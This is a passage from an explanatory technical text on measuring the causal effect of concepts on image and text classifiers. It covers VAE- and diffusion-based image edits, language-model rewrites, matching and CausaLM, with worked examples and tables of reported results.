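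The argument applies to the doctors. Clothes, hairstyle and posture are all linked to gender, so it is not clear that a swap that holds them fixed isolates sex. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already criticised tests that imagine changing a person's race in "otherwise identical units". Weinberger takes up an example from that article in which a man and a woman come to a job interview in the same dress. An employer who reacts badly to the man may be objecting to a man wearing a dress, so the interview is a poor test of how employers treat men in general. Putting a female doctor in a male doctor's clothes could mislead in the same way, though less so if both wear a white coat.

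Weinberger replies that good tests of discrimination change a signal of the category, not the category itself. In a well-known experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out résumés with stereotypically white or black names and counted how many employers called back. They surveyed people to find out which names signaled race, and rejected names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American but which respondents did not perceive that way.

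This does not reduce race to a name. Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Authenticity raises a painting's price because of how society values art. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure that effect, but a seller can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The label affects their offers because they take it as evidence of whether the painting is authentic.

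The reply works especially well for classifiers, because a classifier has access only to the image, while an employer may pick up signals that the experimenter overlooked. Weinberger notes that if all of a category's influence passes through its signals, changing the signals as the category would have changed them gives the category's total effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also grant that one could easily tell a decision-maker about a Catholic who does not attend Mass and observe the decision. They object to what researchers then conclude about the category in society. Editing a photograph is like changing what the decision-maker hears, because it leaves the classifier and society as they were.

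The reply leaves open which signals to change. Weinberger describes a restaging of the first 2016 presidential debate in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, each copying the candidate's words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. But then other gestures would need adjusting too, and it is unclear where the adjustments should stop. Weinberger accepts that in such cases the effect of gender has no clear causal interpretation.

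Replacing sex with perceived sex does not help much. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, call the corresponding approach to race the predominant view in causal inference. According to Weinberger, Kohler-Hausmann objects that if race is a complex social category, the perception of race is just as complex. An analyst changing perceived sex still has to decide whether hair and clothing count as part of it.

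Suppose that a classifier's average "doctor" score is 0.80 for photographs of male doctors. The score falls to 0.76 after an edit that changes only the face and build, and to 0.62 after an edit that also gives each person the hair and clothes typical of female doctors in the collection. The effect of "male" is 0.04 with the first edit and 0.18 with the second. Both figures correctly describe the classifier, and the causal model does not determine which is the effect of sex. "Male" alone is too vague to use as the concept, so it needs a more specific definition, such as "male face and build, with the same hair and clothing".

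So CaCE can still measure how a classifier responds to specified changes in a photograph, despite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. But the objection counts against reading 0.04 as the effect of sex itself, or as proof that the classifier barely discriminates. Someone who believes penalising feminine clothing is a form of sex discrimination would point to the 0.18.

### What only estimation needs

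A definition specifies the number the analyst wants to find. Identification is the separate question of whether unlimited observable data would be enough to determine that number. Pryzant and colleagues address the two in turn, first specifying an intervention on writers and then listing the assumptions that would let someone calculate its effect from existing texts.

CaCE has a definite value only if the classifier's output depends only on its input, the population of scenes is specified, and the generative process covers every required combination and fixes how the concept changes. The concept can be confounded, because the intervention overwrites the value set by h. The drawings of bars were heavily confounded, but redrawing them still gave the exact CaCE.

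Hidden confounding matters when researchers cannot redraw the inputs with only the concept changed. Goyal and colleagues assume there is none when they estimate CaCE using a generative model trained on existing images, and they say that no statistical test can confirm this assumption. If cars in the training images always appear with an unrecorded feature, such as wet roads, the generative model may learn to add wet roads whenever it adds a car. The estimate would then be wrong, although the true CaCE would be unchanged.

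Estimating the effect also requires inputs with every combination of concepts, a condition statisticians call overlap, but defining the effect does not. For text, *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that estimating the effect of one property requires approximating all the other language in the text. If the approximation leaves out something relevant, the estimate is biased.

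Estimating the effect also requires accurate concept labels. Pryzant and colleagues prove that labelling errors only shrink an estimate that adjusts for the rest of the text, provided that the labels are better than chance and the true effect has the same sign for all texts. For example, if politeness raises every score by 0.20, but 10% of the texts labelled polite are impolite and 15% of those labelled impolite are polite, the estimate is 0.20 × (1 − 0.10 − 0.15) = 0.15.

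Confounding and ambiguity can both make two studies of the same concept disagree, but they need different remedies. Randomly assigning patients to a cholesterol treatment removes the confounding, but the ambiguity remains until someone specifies whether the treatment is meant to change HDL or LDL.

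## Estimating the effect with generated images

Adjusting for bicycles gave the right answer in the invented example because bicycles were the only confounder and every cell of the table contained images. Collections of photographs seldom meet either condition. CelebA, for example, has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labeled for the presence or absence of 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses. These attributes make 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, so nearly all the cells would be empty. The labels also omit much that a classifier might respond to, such as the background and the lighting. Goyal and colleagues therefore try to change the concept in the images themselves.

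### When the experimenter builds the images

An experimenter who makes the images can calculate the effect exactly by scoring each test image with and without the concept:

```
true CaCE = (1/n) Σ [ f(image i with the concept) − f(image i without it) ]
```

The result is exact for these test images and this way of changing them.

Goyal and colleagues did this with the drawings of bars and with COCO-Miniplaces, their photographs of rooms with a pasted object. The class is the type of room, and the concept is the presence of the object. They set the amount of confounding by choosing how often the object appeared in each class, and trained a separate classifier on each mix. When they picked two of the 100 types of scene at random, the classifiers usually ignored the object, so the true effect was zero. They chose bathrooms and showers, the pair hardest to tell apart, so that the object would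 be a useful clue. The experiments can show whether an estimator recovers effects of different sizes, but not how common large effects are.

Because the true effects are known, experimenters can test methods meant for ordinary photographs. They give a method only the finished images and their labels, then compare its estimate with the true effect.

### An image generator that takes labels

The method of Goyal and colleagues uses a kind of autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder rebuilds the image from z. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt images resemble the originals. The decoder cannot yet produce new images reliably, because most lists of numbers do not correspond to any plausible picture.

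A variational autoencoder (VAE) solves this problem by making z partly random. For each number in the list, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the decoder receives a random draw from that curve. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

```
loss = reconstruction error
       + KL divergence of the encoder's curves from the standard normal curve
```

The second term pulls the curves towards a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. After training, an analyst can draw random numbers from the standard normal curve and decode them into a new image that resembles the training data.

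In a conditional VAE, both networks also receive the concept label c and the class label l. For the bars, the decoder gets the colour and orientation directly, so z only has to encode what else varies between drawings. Encoding the colour in z too would increase the second term without improving the reconstruction. Ideally, z describes everything except the labels, so changing c while keeping z and l fixed changes only the concept. The decoder stands in for the generative process g, and z for the noise and all the unlabelled concepts.

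### Two estimators

Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. The analyst draws a random z, decodes it once with the concept present and once with it absent, and subtracts the classifier's scores. Repeating this for many draws gives the average:

```
Dec-CaCE = average over z and l of  f(dec(z, 1, l)) − f(dec(z, 0, l))
```

EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image x. The encoder turns x and its labels into z, and the decoder produces a version of the image with the other value of the concept. The analyst compares this version with the original:

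```
x has the concept:     f(x) − f(dec(z, 0, l))
x lacks the concept:   f(dec(z, 1, l)) − f(x)
```

These are Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction, with the encoder recovering the noise. Goyal and colleagues used them to calculate the effect of glasses on the "woman" score for one photograph. The encoder converted the photograph into z, and the decoder rebuilt the face from the same z with the label "eyeglasses" set to 0. The effect was 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48.

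Dec-CaCE estimates the average effect over generated scenes. EncDec-CaCE estimates the effect for each real image, so an analyst can average over any set of images, such as those the classifier gets wrong. Neither method requires access to the classifier's internals. The 2019 version of the paper also tried generating the activations of one of the classifier's layers instead of pixels, which is easier but does require that access. In the four most biased settings, the estimates based on pixels were closer to the true effect.

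### How close the estimates come

The table combines results for the bars from the 2019 version with results for COCO-Miniplaces from the 2020 version. The percentages are the share of images in each class that had the concept (red among horizontal and vertical bars, the object among bathrooms and showers).

| Images | Share with the concept | True CaCE | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
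| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.585 | 0.592 | 0.304 | 1.000 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.476 | 0.491 | 0.262 | 0.987 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.041 | 0.699 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Rooms | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 |
| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |

Dec-CaCE is within about 0.06 of the true effect in every row. EncDec-CaCE is much less reliable. For the rooms, its average error is 0.20, compared with 0.15 for ConExp. It also gives the 99/50 classifier a larger effect than the 95/5 classifier, although the true effect for the 99/50 classifier is little more than half as large. For the bars in the 99/50 setting, it misses almost all of the effect.

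These conditions are favourable for a generator because the VAE had to learn only one patch of pixels for a single fixed object. Adding many kinds of cars to many streets would be much harder. Goyal and colleagues report similar results for coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with colour added.

For CelebA, they trained networks to classify faces as male or female and used blonde hair as the concept. They selected the training photographs to make blonde hair more or less common in each class. Nobody has a second photograph of each person that differs only in hair colour, so the true effect is unknown. Their reference came from StarGAN, another image generator, which takes a photograph and a list of attributes and returns an altered photograph.

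| Blonde women / blonde men | StarGAN | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.440 | 0.706 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.642 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 |

EncDec-CaCE now looks better than Dec-CaCE, since it never differs from the StarGAN reference by more than 0.01. But the StarGAN figures also come from comparing a real photograph with a generated one, so they would share any error this comparison introduces. Both generators also learned from labelled photographs and could have picked up the same correlations. The agreement shows that the result depends little on which of the two generators makes the edits, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than the experiments with a known effect, in which EncDec-CaCE did badly.

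### Why EncDec-CaCE falls short

EncDec-CaCE compares a real image with a rebuilt one. The rebuilt image differs from the original in the concept and in everything the VAE failed to reproduce, and the classifier may respond to both. For an image with the concept, the difference has two parts:

```
f(x) − f(dec(z, 0, l)) = [ f(x) − f(dec(z, 1, l)) ]              change from rebuilding
                       + [ f(dec(z, 1, l)) − f(dec(z, 0, l)) ]   change from the concept
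```

In an invented example, an object adds 0.30 to the "bathroom" score, and rebuilding any image adds 0.20 because blurred tiles look more like a bathroom. If a photograph with the object scores 0.70, the rebuilt version without it scores 0.70 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.60, so the estimated effect is only 0.10. If a photograph lacks the object, the rebuilt version with it gains both amounts, so the estimate is 0.50. The average estimate is the correct 0.30 if half the photographs contain the object, but 0.20 if 75% do.

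This could explain part of the error in the 99/50 settings, where about three quarters of the images have the concept if the classes are equally large. It does not explain the error in the 99/1 settings, where about half the images have the concept and a constant shift would cancel out. In those settings, the altered images' scores must have been too close to the originals'. z may still have contained traces of the concept, which the decoder reproduced regardless of the label. Randomly drawn values of z may contain such traces less often, which would explain why Dec-CaCE did better.

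The procedure does not always have this problem. In the 2019 version of the room experiment, the true effect in the 99/1 setting was 0.611. EncDec-CaCE estimated 0.566, slightly closer than Dec-CaCE's estimate of 0.542.

An analyst can avoid the mismatch by decoding the same z with both values of the concept and comparing the two rebuilt images. The estimate then applies to the rebuilt image, so it is useful only if that image resembles the photograph. *PRISM* (2025), a method for editing medical images, checks the resemblance by having the generator reproduce each image without edits. The generator preserved many details but reproduced small text poorly. Running the classifier on such copies would show how much of an estimate comes from the rebuilding. In the eyeglasses example, if a rebuilt photograph with the glasses still on had scored 0.80 instead of 0.88, the effect of the glasses would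 be 0.40 rather than 0.48.

### Holding the class fixed

Both estimators change the concept while keeping the class label fixed, so they measure an effect within each class. Goyal and colleagues condition on the class partly to get these separate effects and partly because conditioning improves the generator. In the invented bicycle example, the CaCE of 0.15 is the average of the effects in the two classes, 0 with a bicycle and 0.30 without. Reporting the effect for only one class would answer a narrower question.

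The class label also removes confounding, and this may matter more than the generated images. Suppose the VAE is perfect, so that decoding random values of z with labels c and l produces exactly the mix of images that have those labels in the data. The average score of the decoded images is then the average score of the real ones:

```
average over z of f(dec(z, c, l)) = E[f(I) | C = c, L = l]

Dec-CaCE = Σ_l P(l) × ( E[f(I) | C = 1, L = l] − E[f(I) | C = 0, L = l] )
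```

The last line is ConExp calculated within each class and then averaged, which is backdoor adjustment for the class alone. An analyst could calculate it from the original images without a generator. EncDec-CaCE has the same average if the encoder and decoder match the data perfectly.

This explains why Dec-CaCE worked so well on the bars and rooms. The experimenters had assigned the concept by class, so the class was the only confounder, and the generator received it as a label. ConExp does not use the class, so part of Dec-CaCE's advantage comes from the label. But unlike adjustment, a generator produces an altered version of each image, and it can fill in rare combinations, such as the 1% of showers with the object, by drawing on what it learned from other images.

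Holding the class fixed can distort the estimate when the concept influences the class label. Suppose annotators label faces as attractive or not, and makeup makes them more likely to choose "attractive". Faces they label unattractive despite makeup will then tend to differ from other faces in other ways, such as having a worse expression. A generator that adds makeup while keeping the label "unattractive" may add those differences too.

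### How confounding gets into the edits

A generator may add whatever usually accompanies a concept, as with the cars and wet roads. In another invented example, blonde hair raises a classifier's "woman" score by 0.10 and makeup raises it by 0.30. Among photographs of the same class, 70% of people with blonde hair and 40% of the others wear makeup. If the generator has no label for makeup, changing everyone's hair from non-blonde to blonde also raises the share wearing makeup from 40% to 70%. The estimated effect of blonde hair is then 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.19, almost twice the true value. Even a perfect generator would give 0.19 without a makeup label, so sharper images would not help.

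*Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a collection of faces in which the older people are mostly men and the younger people mostly women. An image editor trained on these faces may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her older. Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and labels alone almost never determine how a particular image would have looked with one feature changed. Knowing the causal relationships between the features isn't enough either. They instead approximate the changed image, preserving the features a user asks to keep.

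The proof concerns altered versions of particular images, so it applies most directly to estimates for single photographs. Labelled images can still determine an average effect if the labels cover every confounder and every combination occurs, but these conditions get harder to meet as confounding increases. Reddy (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, notes that counterfactual images also become harder to generate, so the method is least dependable when confounding is strong, which is also when simple association is most misleading.

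Adding labels for the confounders helps the generator keep them separate from the concept being changed. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* uses StarGAN to alter CelebA faces and warns that a generator with a label only for "young" may learn to add grey hair when it ages a face. If "grey hair" is also a label, training penalises the generator for confusing the two, and the analyst can then decide whether ageing a face should also add grey hair. For one photograph of a woman, making her old without adding grey hair or glasses left the prediction at "young", but adding either one changed it to "old". The probability that ageing her would change the prediction was 0.121 with a causal model of how age affects hair and glasses, and zero when the concepts were treated as independent.

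### Two diagnostic tests

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator and apply them to coloured MNIST. In one, the concept is the class itself. Changing a 3 into a 7 should have a large effect on any classifier that recognises digits. The effect is largest when the classifier moves from certainty about one digit to certainty about another. One probability then falls by 1, another rises by 1 and the other eight stay at 0, so the mean absolute change is 2/10 = 0.2. The reported effect was 0.152, about three quarters of that maximum. Goyal and colleagues call this a ground-truth effect, but a handwritten 3 has no true counterpart as a 7, so the altered digits must have come from the generator.

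The other check uses a dummy concept, assigned at random to half the images of each digit. The concept is unrelated to the class, so the classifier should ignore it. The estimated effect was 0.003.

A generator that ignored its labels would pass the dummy test but fail the other one. Goyal and colleagues say that failing either test suggests the estimate is substantially wrong, but passing both does not prove it correct. Neither test detects confounding. A random concept isn't correlated with other features, so the generator has no reason to change them too, and the class would still have a large effect even if the generator made extra changes to the image. The generator that adds makeup to blonde people could therefore pass both tests and still give an estimate of 0.19 instead of 0.10.

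A harder test would use a made-up label that analysts give mostly to slanted digits. The label is not in the image, so its true effect is zero. If the generator slants digits whenever the label is on, and the classifier responds to slant, the estimated effect would be nonzero.

### Doing without concept labels

Training the VAE requires a concept label for every image. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, criticise CaCE for this and for relying on an average effect. They train a VAE without concept labels, encouraging some of the numbers in z to strongly influence the classifier's output while the others account for the remaining variation. They measure influence by mutual information, which is zero only if the output is independent of those numbers, so opposite effects on different images do not cancel out, as they can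 in CaCE.

The drawback is that nobody chooses the concepts in advance. A person has to vary each number, look at how the images change, and decide what the number represents. This suits someone looking for unexpected influences, but someone who wants to know the effect of eyeglasses may find that no single number represents eyeglasses.

### Diffusion models and image editors

Most newer work replaces the VAE with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. One common way to edit a photograph is to run this process in reverse to find the corresponding noise, change an attribute, and remove the noise again. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, describe these steps as abduction, action and prediction, the same sequence as in EncDec-CaCE.

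The edited attribute often comes out too weak, so a setting called guidance exaggerates it. At each step, the model predicts the noise with and without the attributes and multiplies the difference by a weight ω:

```
prediction = without attributes + ω × (with attributes − without attributes)
```

A weight above 1 strengthens all the attributes, including those that should stay the same. If the attributes of a medical image are disease, sex and race, strengthening the disease can also exaggerate signs of the patient's sex. The change in a classifier's score would then mix several effects. Xia and colleagues stress that the guidance itself causes this, so it can happen even with a correct causal graph. They give each group of attributes its own weight and report fewer unwanted changes, but the user still has to specify which attributes the intervention should affect. *Diffusion Counterfactual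 Generation with Semantic Abduction* tries to let users control the trade-off between making the requested change and keeping the person recognisable.

General-purpose diffusion models make it practical to test many concepts. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) uses a model that handles both images and text to list relevant concepts, from broad ones such as "beard" to particular styles of beard. A diffusion model adds each concept to the same set of photographs, and a search keeps the concepts with the highest average score. Because the starting photographs are the same for every concept, this ranks concepts by the average change in score. The paper also describes a measure of influence based on the average absolute change, but random flaws in the edits can inflate it. Because "add a beard" is ambiguous, it is useful to test particular styles and see whether the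 effect depends on the kind of beard.

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) let a language model run the experiments. The language model proposes an attribute that a vision model might rely on, tests this by editing or generating images, and revises the proposal if the vision model's scores do not fit. It concluded that CLIP, a widely used image model, recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds, and that a detector designed for self-driving cars relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

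To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known dependencies. Each model combines an object detector with a check for an attribute, and multiplies the detector's score by a fixed factor if the attribute is missing. With a factor of 0.25, for example, a score of 0.8 would fall to 0.2, so the effect on that image would be 0.6. This extends the idea behind the bars and rooms to many more attributes, although the agent's task is to name the attribute, not to estimate the size of its effect.

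The agent checks its conclusions by generating one set of images with the attribute and another set without it. This avoids the correlations in the vision model's training data but may introduce the image generator's own. If the generator draws teachers outside classrooms as younger or more casually dressed, the difference in scores will include the effects of age and clothing. Making both sets by editing the same photographs reduces this risk.

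Other recent methods use similar images to study changes that flip a classifier's prediction. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets users switch concepts on and off, but looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* counts how often predictions flip. Adding grey hair changed the prediction to "old" for 58% of the men and 18% of the women whom its age classifier had considered young. According to the paper, poor images of grey hair may have contributed to one such flip. Counting flips can give different results from CaCE because it includes a fall in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 but not a much larger fall from 0.99 to 0.51.

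Even current image-editing models make mistakes that affect the estimates. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) shows edits that failed to remove some vehicles, failed to turn sunny weather cloudy, or moved and recoloured the vehicles while changing the weather. The paper suggests that the editing model's biases prevent it from producing certain combinations of attributes. If an edit does nothing in 20% of images, a true effect of 0.30 will be estimated as 0.24. If an edit meant to change the weather also recolours the vehicles, the estimated effect of the weather will include the effect of their colour.

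Someone therefore has to check the edits without relying on the classifier under study. *PRISM* uses a classifier to confirm that only the intended attribute of a medical image has changed. That is reasonable if the classifier is trustworthy, but otherwise an unchanged score could mean either that the classifier ignores the concept or that the edit failed.

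## Estimating the effect for text

Changing a concept in a text is harder than redrawing a red bar in green, because the concept is often spread over many words. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of articles about a politician. Even with the name deleted, a classifier could probably tell from the rest of the article who it was about. An analyst can estimate the effect of such a concept by having the text rewritten, by finding a similar real text in which the concept differs, or by removing the concept from the network's internal representation of the text.

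### Rewriting with a language model

Abraham and colleagues had people edit the restaurant reviews, which is slow and expensive. Gat and colleagues give the job to a language model. The analyst has to supply a causal graph of the concepts, and the procedure is then:

1. Choose the concept to change and use the graph to sort the others into confounders, consequences of the chosen concept, and colliders, which are common effects of the concept and something else.
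2. Write a prompt that gives the concept's new value and lists what must stay the same: the confounders and, for a direct effect, the consequences, but never the colliders.
3. Have the language model rewrite the text, preferably several times.
4. Run the classifier on the original and on the rewrites, and average the differences.

A reviewer's own star rating is a collider, because food and service both influence it. If the language model had to make the service worse without lowering the rating, it would need to improve something else, and the measured effect of service would include the effect of that improvement.

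Gat and colleagues demonstrate the prompts on a patient's message about a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their graph, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, and a bad cough can itself cause a sore throat. For the direct effect, they told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the other two symptoms, and it changed only the sentences about the cough. For the total effect, they told it to keep the loss of taste and mentioned that a cough could affect the throat. One rewrite left the sore throat largely unchanged, and another made it milder.

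Both rewrites are plausible, but the total effect depends on how often each one occurs. In an invented example, a classifier gives a disease a probability of 0.7 for the original message, 0.5 if only the cough eases and 0.3 if the throat eases too. If a milder cough would ease the throat in 60% of patients, the total effect is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.32. If the language model eases the throat in only 20% of its rewrites, the estimate is −0.24. Gat and colleagues suggest weighting the rewrites to correct the estimate, but the analyst would need to know the true rate, which is 60% here.

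Rewrites also reflect what the language model associates with a concept. When GPT-4 was asked to rewrite a tweet about feminism as if a farmer had written it, it added "gosh" and a mention of being out in the fields. The difference in a classifier's output is then the effect of what GPT-4 associates with farmers' writing.

### Ranking concepts correctly

Sometimes an analyst only needs to know which of two concepts has the larger effect, for example whether a hiring model responds more to gender or to experience. Gat and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for explanation methods, which they call order-faithfulness. If S is the score that a method gives to a change in a concept, the method is order-faithful if, for any two changes:

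```
E[S(change 1)] > E[S(change 2)]   exactly when   CaCE(change 1) > CaCE(change 2)
```

The scores do not have to equal the effects or be proportional to them. The condition compares signed effects, so a change that lowers the output by 0.4 ranks below one that raises it by 0.1. Ranking concepts by importance would require comparing the absolute sizes of the effects instead.

Gat and colleagues prove that approximate counterfactuals satisfy the condition if their errors average out:

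```
f(rewrite) = f(true counterfactual) + error,   where the average error is 0
```

The average difference between the rewrites then equals the CaCE, so the order must be right. This part of the theorem follows almost directly from the assumption, and it does not show that any particular language model meets that assumption. Suppose one concept has an effect of 0.30 but half of its rewrites fail to change anything, while another has an effect of 0.20 and only 10% of its rewrites fail. The estimates are 0.15 and 0.18, which puts the concepts in the wrong order. Generating ten rewrites of each text reduces random errors but does not change this kind of error.

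The second part of the theorem concerns methods that use only the texts, the classifier's outputs and the labels of the concept in question. ConExp is one of them. Gat and colleagues show that for any such method there is a situation in which it ranks two concepts wrongly. Suppose the method correctly gives concept C₁ a higher score than C₂, and the true effects differ by d. The proof adds a hidden variable C₀, which in the data is 0 exactly when C₁ has its starting value c₁, and a new classifier:

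```
f′ = f + 2d × [C₁ = c₁] − 2d × [C₀ = 0]
```

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. In the data the two extra terms always cancel, so f′ gives the same outputs as f and the method gives the same scores. An intervention that moves C₁ away from c₁ leaves C₀ alone, so only the first term disappears. The effect of C₁ falls by 2d, which puts it below the effect of C₂. (In the printed proof the two extra terms have the opposite signs, which would raise the effect of C₁, but swapping them solves the problem.)

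The new classifier responds to C₀ directly, whereas CaCE assumes that concepts affect the output only through the input. Gat and colleagues suggest that C₀ might alter the text before it reaches the classifier, but the conclusion can be reached without this construction. In an invented example, a classifier scores reviews by the formula 0.2 + 0.6 × good food + 0.1 × quiet room and ignores service. If the food is good in 90% of the reviews with good service and 10% of the others, the ConExp of service is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If quiet rooms are unrelated to the food, their ConExp is 0.10. ConExp therefore ranks service far above quiet rooms, although the true effect of service is 0 and that of quiet rooms is 0.10.

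Comparing only reviews with the same opinion of the food would restore the right order. The theorem's definition of a non-causal method excludes this comparison because it also uses the food labels. So the argument against association applies only to methods that ignore confounders, and rewriting reviews is one of several ways to account for them.

### Rewriting twice

A language model prompted to edit a text rarely makes only the requested change. It may also correct spelling, tidy grammar or shorten sentences, and a classifier may respond to these changes too. EncDec-CaCE has the same problem because it compares a real photograph with a rebuilt one.

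*RATE*, the method for reward models, deals with this by rewriting each response twice. A response that lacks the concept is rewritten to include it, and the result is then rewritten to remove it again. The analyst compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

```
one rewrite:    R(rewrite(x, 1)) − R(x)
two rewrites:   R(rewrite(x, 1)) − R(rewrite(rewrite(x, 1), 0))
```

R is the reward model's score. For a response that already has the concept, the analyst removes it first and then restores it.

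Suppose a positive tone adds 0.3 to a response's score and correct spelling adds 0.4. A negative response full of typing errors scores 1.0. Rewriting it to be positive also corrects the spelling, so the rewrite scores 1.7, and the estimate from this one rewrite is 1.7 − 1.0 = 0.7. Rewriting the positive version to be negative again leaves the spelling correct and gives a score of 1.4. The difference between the two rewrites is 1.7 − 1.4 = 0.3, the true effect of tone.

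As with EncDec-CaCE, the errors from a single rewrite cancel in the average if half the responses are positive. Two rewrites give 0.3 for each response, so the average is also 0.3 whatever share of the responses is positive.

The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the concept. If the language model lengthens responses when it makes them positive and shortens them when it makes them negative, the effect of length remains in the estimate. The second rewrite may also polish the text further. If this raises the score by 0.1, the estimate for the negative response falls to 0.2 and the estimate for the positive one rises to 0.4.

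### Finding a matching text

Instead of writing a new review in which the service is good, an analyst can search for one. Matching, an old technique in medical and social research, pairs each case with a similar case that received a different treatment. For a text x whose concept has the value c, the match is:

```
match(x) = the text x′ with C = c′ that has the highest similarity to x

estimated effect = f(match(x)) − f(x)
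```

The estimate depends on what counts as similar. The two texts have to agree on the confounders. If the first review praises the food and complains about the service, the match should also praise the food. The rules for consequences and colliders are the same as for rewriting.

Differences in length and style between a review and its match can also distort the estimate. Suppose a classifier has learned that long reviews tend to be negative. If length is unrelated to service, some matches will be longer than the original and others shorter, and the differences will cancel out over many reviews. They may not cancel out over a few reviews, and they distort the estimate for any single review. Gat and colleagues therefore look for matches that also share the original's style.

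General measures of similarity are not designed for this. A program that compares the overall meaning of texts may prefer a review of the same dish to one with the same opinions. Gat and colleagues train a network to place reviews in a space where distance reflects the causal graph. For each review, they collect four kinds of text, listed here from the most to the least suitable match:

- versions in which ChatGPT changed only the concept under study
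- real reviews that agree on all the confounders
- versions in which ChatGPT changed the wrong concept
- real reviews that disagree on at least one confounder

Training pushes the similarities into this order. For each of the six pairs of categories, the loss compares the more suitable text with the less suitable one:

```
loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ]
```

Here s₊ is the similarity of the more suitable text to the original, s₋ is that of the less suitable text, and τ is 0.1. If s₊ is 0.9 and s₋ is 0.7, the loss is about 0.13. If they are swapped, the loss is about 2.13, so training changes the network much more.

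Matching uses the language model only during training, so it is fast afterwards. Estimating effects for 100 reviews took 0.27 seconds, compared with 245 seconds when ChatGPT wrote a new version of each one. But rewriting was more accurate, mainly because the collection of reviews often contained no good match. When Gat and colleagues added the human-edited versions to the collection, their network found them, and matching became more accurate than rewriting.

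Gat and colleagues had only about 730 reviews to search for matches. Four aspects with three possible opinions each make 81 combinations, so an even spread would give about nine reviews per combination, and fewer that also matched in style. Averaging over several matches reduces the influence of any one review's peculiarities, but each additional match is less similar to the original. In one of Gat and colleagues' tests, the error was lowest with about 20 matches, and with 100 it was as high as with one.

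### Removing the concept inside the network

Feder and colleagues considered it infeasible to generate realistic counterfactual texts, so they developed CausaLM, which leaves the text as it is and changes the network that processes it. BERT turns a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, which a classifier uses to make a prediction. CausaLM produces a second version of BERT whose representation contains as little information as possible about the concept under study, called the treated concept. This representation should still contain information about the control concepts, which are the suspected confounders.

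To achieve this, they continue BERT's training with two extra tasks:

```
loss = language loss + control loss − λ × treated loss
```

The language loss comes from BERT's original tasks, such as guessing hidden words. The control loss is the error of a small classifier that predicts the control concept from the representation, and the treated loss is the error of another that predicts the treated concept. The classifiers learn to predict well, but because of the minus sign, BERT's weights change in the direction that makes the treated concept harder to predict. This is called adversarial training, and λ sets its strength.

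Feder and colleagues then train one classifier on the original version of BERT and another on the altered version, and compare their probabilities for the same texts:

```
TReATE = average over texts of  Σ | probability from original − probability from altered |
```

The sum runs over the classes. TReATE stands for "textual representation-based average treatment effect".

They tested the method on two kinds of text for which they could construct counterfactuals. In product and film reviews, the concept was the use of adjectives, and the counterfactual was the same review without its adjectives. The other texts were 33,738 artificial sentences about people's moods, in which names indicated gender and race, and pronouns also indicated gender. The counterfactual for each of these sentences used a name from the other group and changed the pronouns where necessary. For each concept, they made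 three versions of the data that differed in how strongly the concept was correlated with the label. INLP, in the last column, is another removal method.

| Concept | Correlation with label | True effect | CausaLM | ConExp | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.056 | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| Adjectives | 0.400 | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives | 0.760 | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
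| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
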